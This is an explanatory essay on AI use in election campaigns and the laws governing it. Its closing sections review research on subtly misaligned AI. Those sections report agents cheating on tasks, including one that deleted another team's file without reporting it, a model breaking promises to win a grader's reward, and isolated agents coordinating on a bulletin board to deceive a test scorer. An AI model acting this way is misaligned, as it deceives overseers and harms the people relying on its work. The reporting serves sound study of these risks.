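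Republican candidates' scores were only about 5 per cent higher than Democrats'. This gap can't be compared directly with the split in the midterms, because the data stop in 2025 and leave out video advertisements and outside groups. But if Democrats had a general objection to generative AI, we would expect to see it in their websites and posts too. Incumbency seems to have mattered more than party, since incumbents' scores were about 20 per cent lower than challengers'. Incumbents may have more to lose from an embarrassing mistake, or they may have had more staff to write for them.

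Hardly any of these candidates disclosed their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the text of the campaign websites and found only one statement that a site contained AI-made content. They also checked 505 posts on X with images that their detector had flagged, and found no disclosure by either the candidate or the platform. Some of those images may have been real, because in a test on 340 images from an earlier study, the detector wrongly flagged about one in ten of those labelled as not made by AI. But even if only half of the 505 posts had AI-made images, about 250 posts lacked a disclosure.

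Much of the AI that campaigns use is invisible to voters. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools, mostly for outreach and office tasks. AI detectors found no AI in the published material of 48 per cent of them. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Google's Gemini to write code and analyse data. An official told Axios that the committee chose Gemini because it works well with the committee's existing tools, and that staff had used AI more since the policy began.

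Campaigns can also let others break a norm for them. Fans of Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, made many of the AI videos that brought him attention, and Pratt shared them on his own pages. The deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress came from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit. A candidate who benefits from such a video can truthfully say the campaign didn't make it.

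## Which laws slowed adoption?

Laws have changed campaigns' behaviour most where a broadcaster, phone company or online platform could refuse a message before voters received it. Laws that require campaigns to label their own AI-made material have had much less visible effect. All these laws apply regardless of how well a tool works, so they can slow the adoption of good tools as easily as bad ones.

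### Britain's ban on television advertising

Britain has banned paid political advertising on television since commercial television began in the 1950s. The current ban, in the Communications Act 2003, also covers radio, and it applies to pressure groups as well as parties, all year round. The larger parties get free broadcasts instead. Clearcast, a private company, checks most television advertisements before they air. Broadcasters also need a licence from the regulator, Ofcom, so a party could break the ban only if a channel was willing to risk its licence to air the advertisement.

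British parties therefore spend nothing on television airtime, while a typical US congressional campaign spends nearly half its budget on it. The two countries differ in many other ways, but a British party can't buy airtime however much it fears its rivals.

The ban does not cover the internet, so it did nothing to slow digital advertising. According to Britain's Electoral Commission, digital advertising grew from 0.3 per cent of campaigners' reported advertising spending in 2011 to 42.8 per cent in 2017. The ban probably didn't cause much of this growth, because American campaigns also moved online in those years, and they could buy as much television advertising as they liked.

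### Limits on spending

Since 1883, Britain has limited how much parliamentary candidates can spend, but it set no limit for national parties until 2000. The political scientist Alexander Fouirnaies studied elections to the House of Commons from 1885 to 2019, using changes in the formula that raised the limit in some constituencies but not others. Where the limit rose, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising. Fewer people stood, the races became less competitive and incumbents gained a larger advantage. So the limits restrained some candidates, even though the average candidate in recent elections has spent only a third of the maximum.

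A spending limit can also make campaigns choose their tools more carefully. Without one, a campaign that wants a doubtful tool can raise more money for it. A campaign at its limit has to give up something else, so the tool must be more reliable to be worth buying. The limit has this effect only if the tool is expensive. A British candidate in 2024 could spend up to about £20,000 in the final weeks, and texting 70,000 voters at 3p each would use only about a tenth of that.

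Enforcement usually comes after the vote, once campaigns have filed their accounts. In July 2018, two years after the referendum on European Union membership, the Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave, the main campaign for leaving, £61,000 for offences that included overspending by almost £500,000. The commission ruled that a smaller group's spending with a Canadian digital advertising firm was part of a common plan with Vote Leave, which put Vote Leave over its limit.

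The United States has no equivalent limits, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that capping candidates' spending violates freedom of speech.

### Consent for automated calls

The main American law on robocalls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, bans using an automatic dialler or an artificial or recorded voice to call mobile phones unless the person has agreed beforehand. Political calls are not exempt. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, lets campaigns make recorded calls to home landlines without consent, but since 2023 has limited them to three in 30 days.

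The law mattered more as people gave up their landlines. In 2006, when robocalls were most common, only about one American household in eight had only mobile phones. By 2023 about three-quarters of adults lived in such households, so campaigns needed consent to reach most voters with a recording.

Anyone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A robocall costs about five cents, so if only one recipient in 10,000 sued and won, the $500 awards would double the cost of the calls. Lawyers can combine thousands of claims into a class action, which could ruin a small calling firm.

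The best evidence that the ban on robocalls to mobiles restrained campaigns is that political consultants sued to overturn it. In 2015 Congress had exempted calls that collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. The American Association of Political Consultants and other plaintiffs argued that this favoured one kind of speech over another, and asked the courts to strike down the whole ban. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but it removed only the exemption, so the consultants still couldn't make the calls.

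Campaigns moved to text messages instead. To stay outside the rules on automatic diallers, many texting services had a person press a button to send each message. The law kept a human in the process, but that person exercised hardly any judgement. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the term "automatic dialler" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns take phone numbers from voter lists, so most of their texting systems now fall outside the definition.

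The FCC ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. An AI caller like Ashley, which a Pennsylvania candidate had used, therefore needs a voter's consent before calling a mobile phone, even if it can hold a conversation. The ruling doesn't affect bots that answer voters by text. Its force in private lawsuits has been less certain since 2025, when the Supreme Court decided in another case that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the law.

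### The fake Biden robocall

The FCC issued that ruling 18 days after thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The call, two days before the state's 2024 presidential primary, urged them to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) says Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and had an acquaintance make the recording for $150. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls in one evening. At five cents each, they would have cost about $480.

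Kramer had the calls display the phone number of someone connected with a campaign to write in Biden's name. The FCC fined him $6 million, the best-known penalty for a political deepfake, but the fine was for the false caller ID and not for the fake voice. The agency did not accuse him or Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, of breaking the 1991 law (Inside Global Tech, 2024).

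| Who | Outcome | Time after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom | Agreed to pay $1 million | 7 months |
| Kramer, FCC case | $6 million fine, which he refused to pay | 8 months |
| Two calling companies | Consent judgment | 16 months |
| Kramer, criminal trial | Acquitted | 17 months |
| Kramer, voters' lawsuit | Ordered to pay $22,500, which he refused to pay | 22 months |

Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI, and argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not authorised it. The jury acquitted him on all charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He ignored the civil case, in which the court awarded three voters $7,500 each and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal reported in December 2025 that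 he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

Kramer may never have to pay the FCC. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that the FCC's fines do not bind anyone until the Justice Department wins a jury trial. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so it has until September 2029 in Kramer's case. Until then the fine earns no interest, and he faces no penalty for not paying.

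The intermediary companies settled sooner. The FCC first sought $2 million from Lingo, which agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully (WBUR, 2024). Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting, which had placed the calls for Kramer, accepted a judgment in the voters' lawsuit (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Consent Judgment*, 2025). Unlike a consultant, who can ignore a regulator's letters, a phone company needs the regulator's goodwill to stay in business. But even the fastest of these penalties came months after the primary.

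### Europe's rules on political advertising

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label naming who paid for them and the election they concern. Online advertisers can target people using personal data only if those people explicitly consent, and can't profile them using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 6 per cent of their annual turnover.

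Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply with the regulation, although it did not ban such ads. Both complained that the rules were too broad or too hard to apply. For campaigns, the result was close to a ban on advertising through two of the largest channels, and it applied to every party at once.

Campaigns stayed online, where they could still post for free, work with influencers and buy space on other websites. The Netherlands held a national election three weeks after the regulation took effect. Days before the vote, reporters revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom had been running a Facebook page with AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, a rival party leader. Wilders apologised. The case shows that unpaid posts could still carry the kind of material that most worries regulators, though it doesn't show that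 the party turned to them because it couldn't buy advertisements.

Nobody has good figures on how much campaigning moved elsewhere, partly because posts and influencers don't appear in the platforms' public records of political advertisements. An earlier case suggests that a platform's withdrawal can be incomplete. Facebook said in 2018 that it would stop selling advertisements for state and local elections in Washington State, which has strict disclosure rules. It kept running some, and in 2022 a judge fined its parent company, Meta, nearly $25 million for not disclosing the required details.

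Parties may not have lost many votes because of the withdrawal. Before the 2020 US election, researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of a random sample of more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks. This had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. If the same is true in Europe, parties had little reason to replace the advertisements with anything as expensive. However, the experiment removed both sides' advertisements, so a party that stopped advertising alone might have done worse.

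### Deepfake laws in American states

The Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, declined in 2024 to write a rule on AI in political advertisements, saying that its existing rules against fraudulent misrepresentation already applied regardless of the technology used. But *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026) counts 31 states with laws on election deepfakes by June 2026, 28 of which generally require disclosure. Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes before elections, and Maryland bans them all year.

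State laws on AI in political advertising vary a good deal. California requires political committees to state that an advertisement was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. In Minnesota, a label is no defence if someone circulates an unauthorised deepfake to injure a candidate or influence an election. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that Colorado and Washington require a label in the file's metadata as well as one that viewers can see or hear.

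American television stations can't do much to enforce these laws against candidates. British broadcasters have to refuse political advertisements, but American law forbids stations to censor a candidate's advertisements, so they have to air even a deepfake, though they can refuse advertisements from outside groups. In most states, enforcement therefore starts when someone who has seen the material complains, often a political opponent.

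Oregon passed its disclosure law for AI campaign ads in 2024, and nobody tested it until 2026. VanderHart (2026), in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*, describes videos that Jonathan Lockwood posted during a Republican primary for Congress. In one, the state's governor, with glowing red eyes, and a Democratic congresswoman, with claws, terrorise children in a satanic ritual. A Democrat running in another district complained on 15 May, and Lockwood lost the primary that month. State officials were still investigating in July.

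Oregon's law covers only depictions that "a reasonable person would believe" show a real individual, and it exempts satire and parody. Lockwood denied breaking it, and he may well be right. The maximum fine is $10,000, or about three cents for each of the more than 300,000 views of the ritual video alone.

New York also requires disclosure. An advertisement for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, showed AI-made versions of his opponent Kathy Hochul and New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani chatting in a park. According to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026), small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but nothing mentioned AI. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August.

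Republican state representative Matthew Bierlein, a co-sponsor of Michigan's disclaimer law, credited it with keeping AI videos obviously fake when their makers could have made them look real and damaging (Michigan Public, 2026). But candidates in Texas made many obviously fake videos without such a law. The Texas Tribune (2026) found images of Democrats as a vampire, a witch and Frankenstein's monster in that year's Senate campaign. A bill to require AI disclosure had passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate. Some Texas candidates added a disclaimer anyway and others did not, much as in New York or Oregon.

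Courts have been harder on bans than on labelling rules. In 2024 California banned deceptive AI-made material about candidates around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement, sued. The law required parodies to carry a label in text as large as any other on the screen, which would have left no room for the picture in his video. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. California's separate labelling rule for political committees was not part of that case. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban but failed to get it suspended, and the social media company X sued over it in 2025. Minnesota's ban was still law in October 2026.

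South Korea has gone further than any American state. Since January 2024 it has banned realistic AI-made campaign material in the 90 days before an election, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Its election commission searches for violations itself and asks platforms to remove them. It found about 390 violations before the April 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. Better detection and easier tools probably both contributed to the rise. The counts include posts by ordinary citizens, so we can't tell from them whether campaigns obeyed.

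### Why an unlabelled advertisement may be legal

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-made advertisements, more than 70 per cent of which carried no AI disclaimer. Many of those without one were probably legal. Higginbotham (2026) reports in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that nineteen states had no deepfake law, including Kansas and Missouri, where AI-made advertisements ran in races from the US Senate to the state legislature.

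Many state restrictions also begin only 60 or 90 days before an election, as FiftyPlusOne points out. The Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 of the 220 advertisements by 4 September, 60 days before the midterms. In a state with a 60-day rule, about three-quarters of the advertisements would therefore have appeared before the rule applied to the general election, although some would have kept running after that date and others would have fallen within the restricted period before a primary.

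Most of the laws also cover only realistic depictions of real people. The Wesleyan count includes minor uses of AI, such as replacing stock footage, which few states would require a campaign to label.

These conditions could matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. About 160 of the 220 advertisements had no disclaimer. Suppose 60 per cent of those ran in states with a disclosure law, half of those ran during the period the law covered, and half of those showed a realistic imitation of a real person. Then 24 advertisements, or about 11 per cent of the 220, would have been illegal. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because nobody has checked each advertisement against the law of the state where it ran.

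Some labelled advertisements may also be illegal, if the label is too small or uses the wrong words. The 70 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for all AI-made advertisements, because searching for disclaimers makes labelled ones easier to find. In the Wesleyan Media Project's first count, in May, 48 per cent had a label.

### Did consultants change what they do?

In March 2026, AAPC asked its members whether state disclosure laws or proposals had affected their firm's approach to AI. About two-thirds of members were at least somewhat familiar with the laws, but fewer than a third of those who answered the question about their firm reported any change. AAPC described most as "not yet making changes".

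This is weak evidence that the laws failed. A consultant who uses AI only to summarise polls has nothing to disclose, and one who already labelled deepfakes had no need to change. The survey also took place eight months before the midterms, when most of the time limits did not yet apply. A survey of only the people who make advertisements, repeated after the election, would be more useful. The association has published a compliance guide, which it promotes in AAPC's *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws*, so some firms evidently want help with the rules.

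### What the more effective rules have in common

Four features might explain why some of these rules changed behaviour more than others. The ratings below are judgements, and five rules are too few to separate the effect of each feature.

| Rule | Few companies to police | Breaches easy to see | Same rule for rivals | Takes effect before the vote | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
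| British television ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| British spending limits | No | No | Yes | Partly | Moderate |
| US consent rule for mobiles | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Large, but campaigns moved to texts |
| EU advertising rules | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Large on Google and Meta |
| US state AI labels | No | Partly | Yes, within a state | Rarely | Little visible so far |

Having few companies to police seems to matter most. Ofcom has a limited number of broadcasters to watch, and two companies' decisions changed online campaigning in 27 countries. A broadcaster or platform could also lose much more from a single political advertisement than it earns, while a candidate may believe the same advertisement will decide the election.

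A law is easier to enforce when people can see breaches, but that is not enough. Millions of people can see that a deepfake on television has no label, but only those who know the state's law can tell whether it needed one. The rule requiring consent for calls to mobiles is simpler, because the person who gets the call knows whether they agreed to it and can sue.

All five rules apply equally to rivals, so equal treatment can't explain why some worked better than others. It may explain why campaigns accept the rules, since a law can serve as the binding agreement that would help both sides in the two-campaign game. About two-thirds of consultants in the AAPC survey wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns, including 82 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans.

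Rules that prevent a breach avoid the problem of late penalties, but a late penalty can still deter if it is large enough. The consent rule, for example, works mostly through lawsuits that end long after the election. Oregon's $10,000 maximum fine is a much weaker deterrent. In the two-campaign game, adopting the bot was worth 0.3 per cent of the value of winning. If winning is worth $1 million to a candidate, adopting is worth $3,000, and a $10,000 fine would deter them only if the chance of paying it were above 30 per cent. If winning is worth $10 million, adopting is worth $30,000, and even a certain fine would not deter them.

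The table leaves out how easily campaigns could switch to something else. Texts replaced robocalls because they were also cheap and reached the same people. British parties had no close substitute for television for half a century, which probably made the ban look more effective than it would if Parliament introduced it today.

### What the rules cost

The television ban also blocks advertisements by groups that have nothing to do with elections. Animal Defenders International could not broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates because the group's aims were political. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that the ban stopped wealthy groups from dominating the airwaves and noted that Animal Defenders could use other media.

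Deepfake laws can burden ordinary political satire, as in the California case. One Republican consultant told AAPC that the state laws were far too broad and regulated methods advertisers had used for decades, since "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors". A deepfake usually looks more like the person than an actor does, but the objection has some merit where a law covers scenes that nobody would mistake for real. A label also tends to make viewers trust an advertisement less, even when it is accurate.

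The effect on challengers depends on the rule. Spending limits seem to help them in Britain, where higher limits strengthened incumbents. Losing online advertising may hurt them. A study of the 2018 US elections by the directors of the Wesleyan Media Project, with Martin and Peskowitz, found that a much wider range of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, because a candidate for a small office can spend a few hundred dollars on advertisements shown only in the district. When Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in Europe, a party leader with a million followers could still reach them for free, but a new candidate with 200 followers lost one of the cheapest ways to become known.

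## What changes when the AI's aims are slightly wrong?

An imperfectly aligned AI can have a large effect that its users never chose, especially if many rivals use systems whose faults skew outcomes in the same direction. Robocalls and television advertisements, by contrast, mostly fail by having little effect.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose 1,000 organisations each let AI make 100 purchases from one of two suppliers, North and South, and 1 per cent of the choices are wrong. That makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. If each mistake is equally likely to favour either supplier, they mostly cancel out. The typical imbalance is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, so one supplier might get 516 mistaken orders and the other 484. But if all the mistakes come from the AI's slight preference for North, the imbalance is 1,000.

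Even a partial bias matters. If 60 per cent of the mistakes favour North, the imbalance is about 200. Better accuracy doesn't solve the problem. An AI that made a tenth as many mistakes, all in North's favour, would still produce an imbalance of 100, three times that of the less accurate but unbiased AI.

The organisations would struggle to notice that the AI's aims were slightly wrong. Each sees about one mistake in 100 decisions, and a single mistake looks the same whether it comes from chance or the AI's preference. Anyone who pooled the records would see the pattern immediately, but rivals rarely show one another their mistakes.

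Errors that cancel out help only when what matters is the combined result of many decisions, such as a supplier's market share or the outcome of an election. If an AI wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person gains nothing when another AI wrongly grants one to somebody else. AIs can also share mistakes without having misaligned aims. A thousand bots with the same outdated list of polling places would all send voters to the same wrong addresses.

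### Do rival systems lean the same way?

Organisations that use the same model share its bias, and spreading them over a few models doesn't help much. Suppose three models each serve a third of the organisations, and each model's mistakes all favour one of two suppliers, chosen by coin toss. All three models favour the same supplier a quarter of the time, which produces the full imbalance of 1,000. The rest of the time, two models favour one supplier and the third favours the other, so the imbalance is about 333, still ten times what random mistakes would produce.

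Models from different companies may also share biases because they learn from much of the same text. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models now, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that comes from the measure, since two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Spiro found no clear sign that experienced human forecasters had begun to copy these errors, but the test was too small to rule it out.

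*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so any group of test-takers would probably agree more often than that. But the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Rivals who each pick one of the best models may therefore get less variety than they expect.

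Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen by lottery. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so a lottery isn't the right standard for firms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises an earlier theoretical result that helps explain why firms might converge anyway. A shared scoring rule can look best to each firm separately and still leave society worse off, because all the firms make the same mistakes.

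Customers can't always correct an AI's bias by giving it better instructions. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared a Meta model before and after it was trained to align with values chosen by its developer. After training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and it gave different weights to the interests of different stakeholders. An organisation that buys such a model also gets the developer's priorities, as does every rival that buys from the same developer. The rigidity has a purpose, because it makes the model harder to talk into something dangerous.

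Faults can also spread between AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and get the result accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Rivals don't usually let their agents read each other's work, so faults are more likely to spread this way through one organisation than across a market.

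### Why competition might spread misaligned AI

Four claims together support the fear that competition will spread AI with slightly wrong aims:

1. Rivals choose AI systems by the performance they can see.
2. Some misaligned aims do not reduce that performance.
3. The harm from those aims falls partly on other people or comes late.
4. A rival that stops using AI while the others continue pays a heavy price.

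If all four are true, organisations could adopt such systems and keep them even when everyone would be better off without them. This could happen even if each organisation had checked everything it could.

### What buyers can see

The claim that rivals choose AI systems by visible performance is close to a truism, since nobody can choose by qualities they can't observe. How much it matters depends on what testing makes visible. For campaigns' texting bots, testing has mostly shown the number of replies. Since the start of December 2026, buyers of AI agents have had a better guide in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of the security company Gray Swan's own safety tests.

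One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
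| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These estimates are imprecise. According to Faisal, the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. The gap also means rivals don't all have to share this fault. Buyers who check the results can avoid the worst systems, and developers have a reason to improve.

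The figure of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat. Many everyday tasks may not, so the figure doesn't show that the model cheats on most of the jobs people give it. The scenarios also don't measure whether a customer's own checks would catch the cheating, or how much damage it would do. Tests can understate the problem too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor used to detect cheating may miss some of it.

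Evidence from deployed systems consists mostly of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated about 79 per cent of them as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we don't know how many tasks they came from. There would be one report for about every 2,800 tasks if users had run 10 million, but one for about every 277,000 if they had run a billion. Many users would also never notice a successful cheat, so they wouldn't report it.

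### Aims that look like good performance

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, both aims produce the same behaviour, so a buyer can't tell which one the model has.

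Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. The documents for one copy implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and those for the other implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

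The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the notable change is the drop to 9 per cent when the documents implied that honesty would score well.

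This is good evidence that high performance can mask a misaligned aim, at least in a model without safety training, but it doesn't show how often that happens in the products people buy. The o3 model is several generations old, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Models can also recognise tests of this kind. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that, so it would look aligned to anyone who didn't read its reasoning.

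### Harm to other people, and harm that comes late

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The attack hit Hugging Face, but OpenAI also faced some of the consequences. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

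An attack on a well-known company gets publicity, which also hurts whoever caused the attack. An AI's slight preference for one supplier would probably never make the news. The claim that harm falls on others is therefore most convincing for small, repeated faults, which are also the hardest to measure.

Delay can mislead people even when the harm will eventually reach them. The theoretical model in *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) assumes that people lower their estimate of the risk after every period without a crisis. Someone who starts with a 30 per cent estimate of the chance of failure, and cuts it by a tenth each quiet year, will reach about 10 per cent after ten years. Meanwhile, everyone relies on AI more, so the true risk rises. Meng points out that the falling estimate depends on people learning only from past crises. Someone who tracked how dependent everyone had become would not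 necessarily grow more relaxed.

### The cost of stopping alone

Meng's model also explains why one person might keep using AI that everyone would be better off using less. A worker's payoff is

u = y − χ · max(0, ȳ − y)

where y is the worker's output, ȳ is the average output and χ sets the penalty for falling below average. Suppose workers produce 100 units with AI and 80 without it, and χ is 0.5. A worker who stops alone loses 20 units of output and pays a penalty of 10. Suppose also that heavy use of AI by the whole group costs each member, whether or not they use it, 25 units in expected losses from failures that hit everyone at once.

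| | Each worker's payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses AI | 75 |
| Everyone stops | 80 |
| One worker stops alone | 45 for that worker |

As in the two-campaign game, all of them would gain by stopping together, but none would stop alone. When everyone uses AI, nobody is below average, so nobody incurs the penalty, but the threat of it is enough to keep them all using AI. The example depends on the shared losses being large. If they were below 20 units, everyone would be right to carry on.

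Giving up AI gets harder with time, because people who let it do their thinking lose the ability to think through the work themselves. Suppose a worker who can produce 80 units unaided needs to produce 75 to keep her job. Today she could stop using AI and still meet the target. If her skill fades by 4 per cent a year without practice, she will be unable to meet it alone within two years. When the AI then makes a serious mistake, she can't slow down to relearn the work without risking her job, so she uses more AI to repair the damage.

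This part of the argument has the least direct evidence. Meng cites an experiment in which consultants with AI did worse than those without it on problems beyond the AI's abilities. But the consultants had hardly had time to lose any skills, so the result shows excessive trust in AI. The model also assumes that AI is useless to someone with no skill of their own, which fits a chatbot that needs careful prompting better than an agent that can finish a day's work alone. Workers can keep a skill by practising it, as the model allows, though those under pressure may not find the time.

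### Can competition correct misaligned aims?

Competition removes some faulty systems, because users drop systems that fail them, but only when users notice the fault. Suppose that of 100 systems, 20 have a fault users notice, 20 have a fault they don't notice, and 60 have neither. If users drop every system with a noticeable fault, the share of faulty systems falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and all the remaining faults are ones users don't notice. Better tests would help users notice more faults.

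Competition could also help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes do as well with several misaligned AIs as with a perfectly aligned one. Its example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Each AI aims to help patients recover but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 8, and each company's AI adds 5 to its own drug and subtracts 5 from its rival's.

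| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's AI | 11 | 3 |
| Company B's AI | 1 | 13 |
| Average | 6 | 8 |

The average matches the doctor's own values, because the companies' biases are opposite. In general, the result requires that some weighted average of the AIs' aims, with no negative weights, come close to the user's. In mathematical terms, the user's aims must lie in or near the convex hull of the AIs' aims. This condition gets easier to meet as more AIs with different aims enter the market.

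Collina and colleagues show that this helps the doctor in three situations. In the first, she consults all the AIs and responds strategically to each one. In the second, she reports her beliefs honestly and chooses imperfectly. This case also requires that a perfectly aligned AI could have taught her roughly how good each option was. In the third, which is closest to how organisations buy software, she tests each AI and uses only the one that serves her best. If she were using an AI that pushed drug A, company B would gain by offering more honest advice and winning her over.

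The condition can fail if the AIs share a bias. Suppose a third drug, a cheap generic, is worth 9 to the patient, but neither company makes it, so both AIs subtract 5 and rate it at 4. Whatever weights the doctor gives the two AIs, at least one of the companies' own drugs averages 7 or more, so the generic never ranks first. The shared errors that Spiro and Kim and colleagues found are therefore a reason to doubt that the condition always holds. On the other hand, Collina and colleagues found that a mixture of models matched real people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

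The guarantee also covers only the user's interests. If a campaign wants to mislead voters, competition between AI suppliers will give it an AI that misleads voters well. To pick the best AI after a trial, the user also has to measure how well each one actually served her, including any harm that comes later.

### What happens in a race to build powerful AI?

Developers may also tolerate wrong aims because fixing them takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

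A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, so e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

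| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can still be safer for everyone to know both capabilities than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 0 per cent in the table becomes 60 per cent.

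This finding isn't a reason to hide safety tests, because the dangerous information in the model is how close rivals are to winning, while Gray Swan publishes how rivals' systems misbehave. The model also makes the extreme assumption that any lead, however small, wins outright. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lets the value of a small lead vary. The model's assumption about disasters is mild, because a disaster hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone else, which gives every team a selfish reason for some caution.

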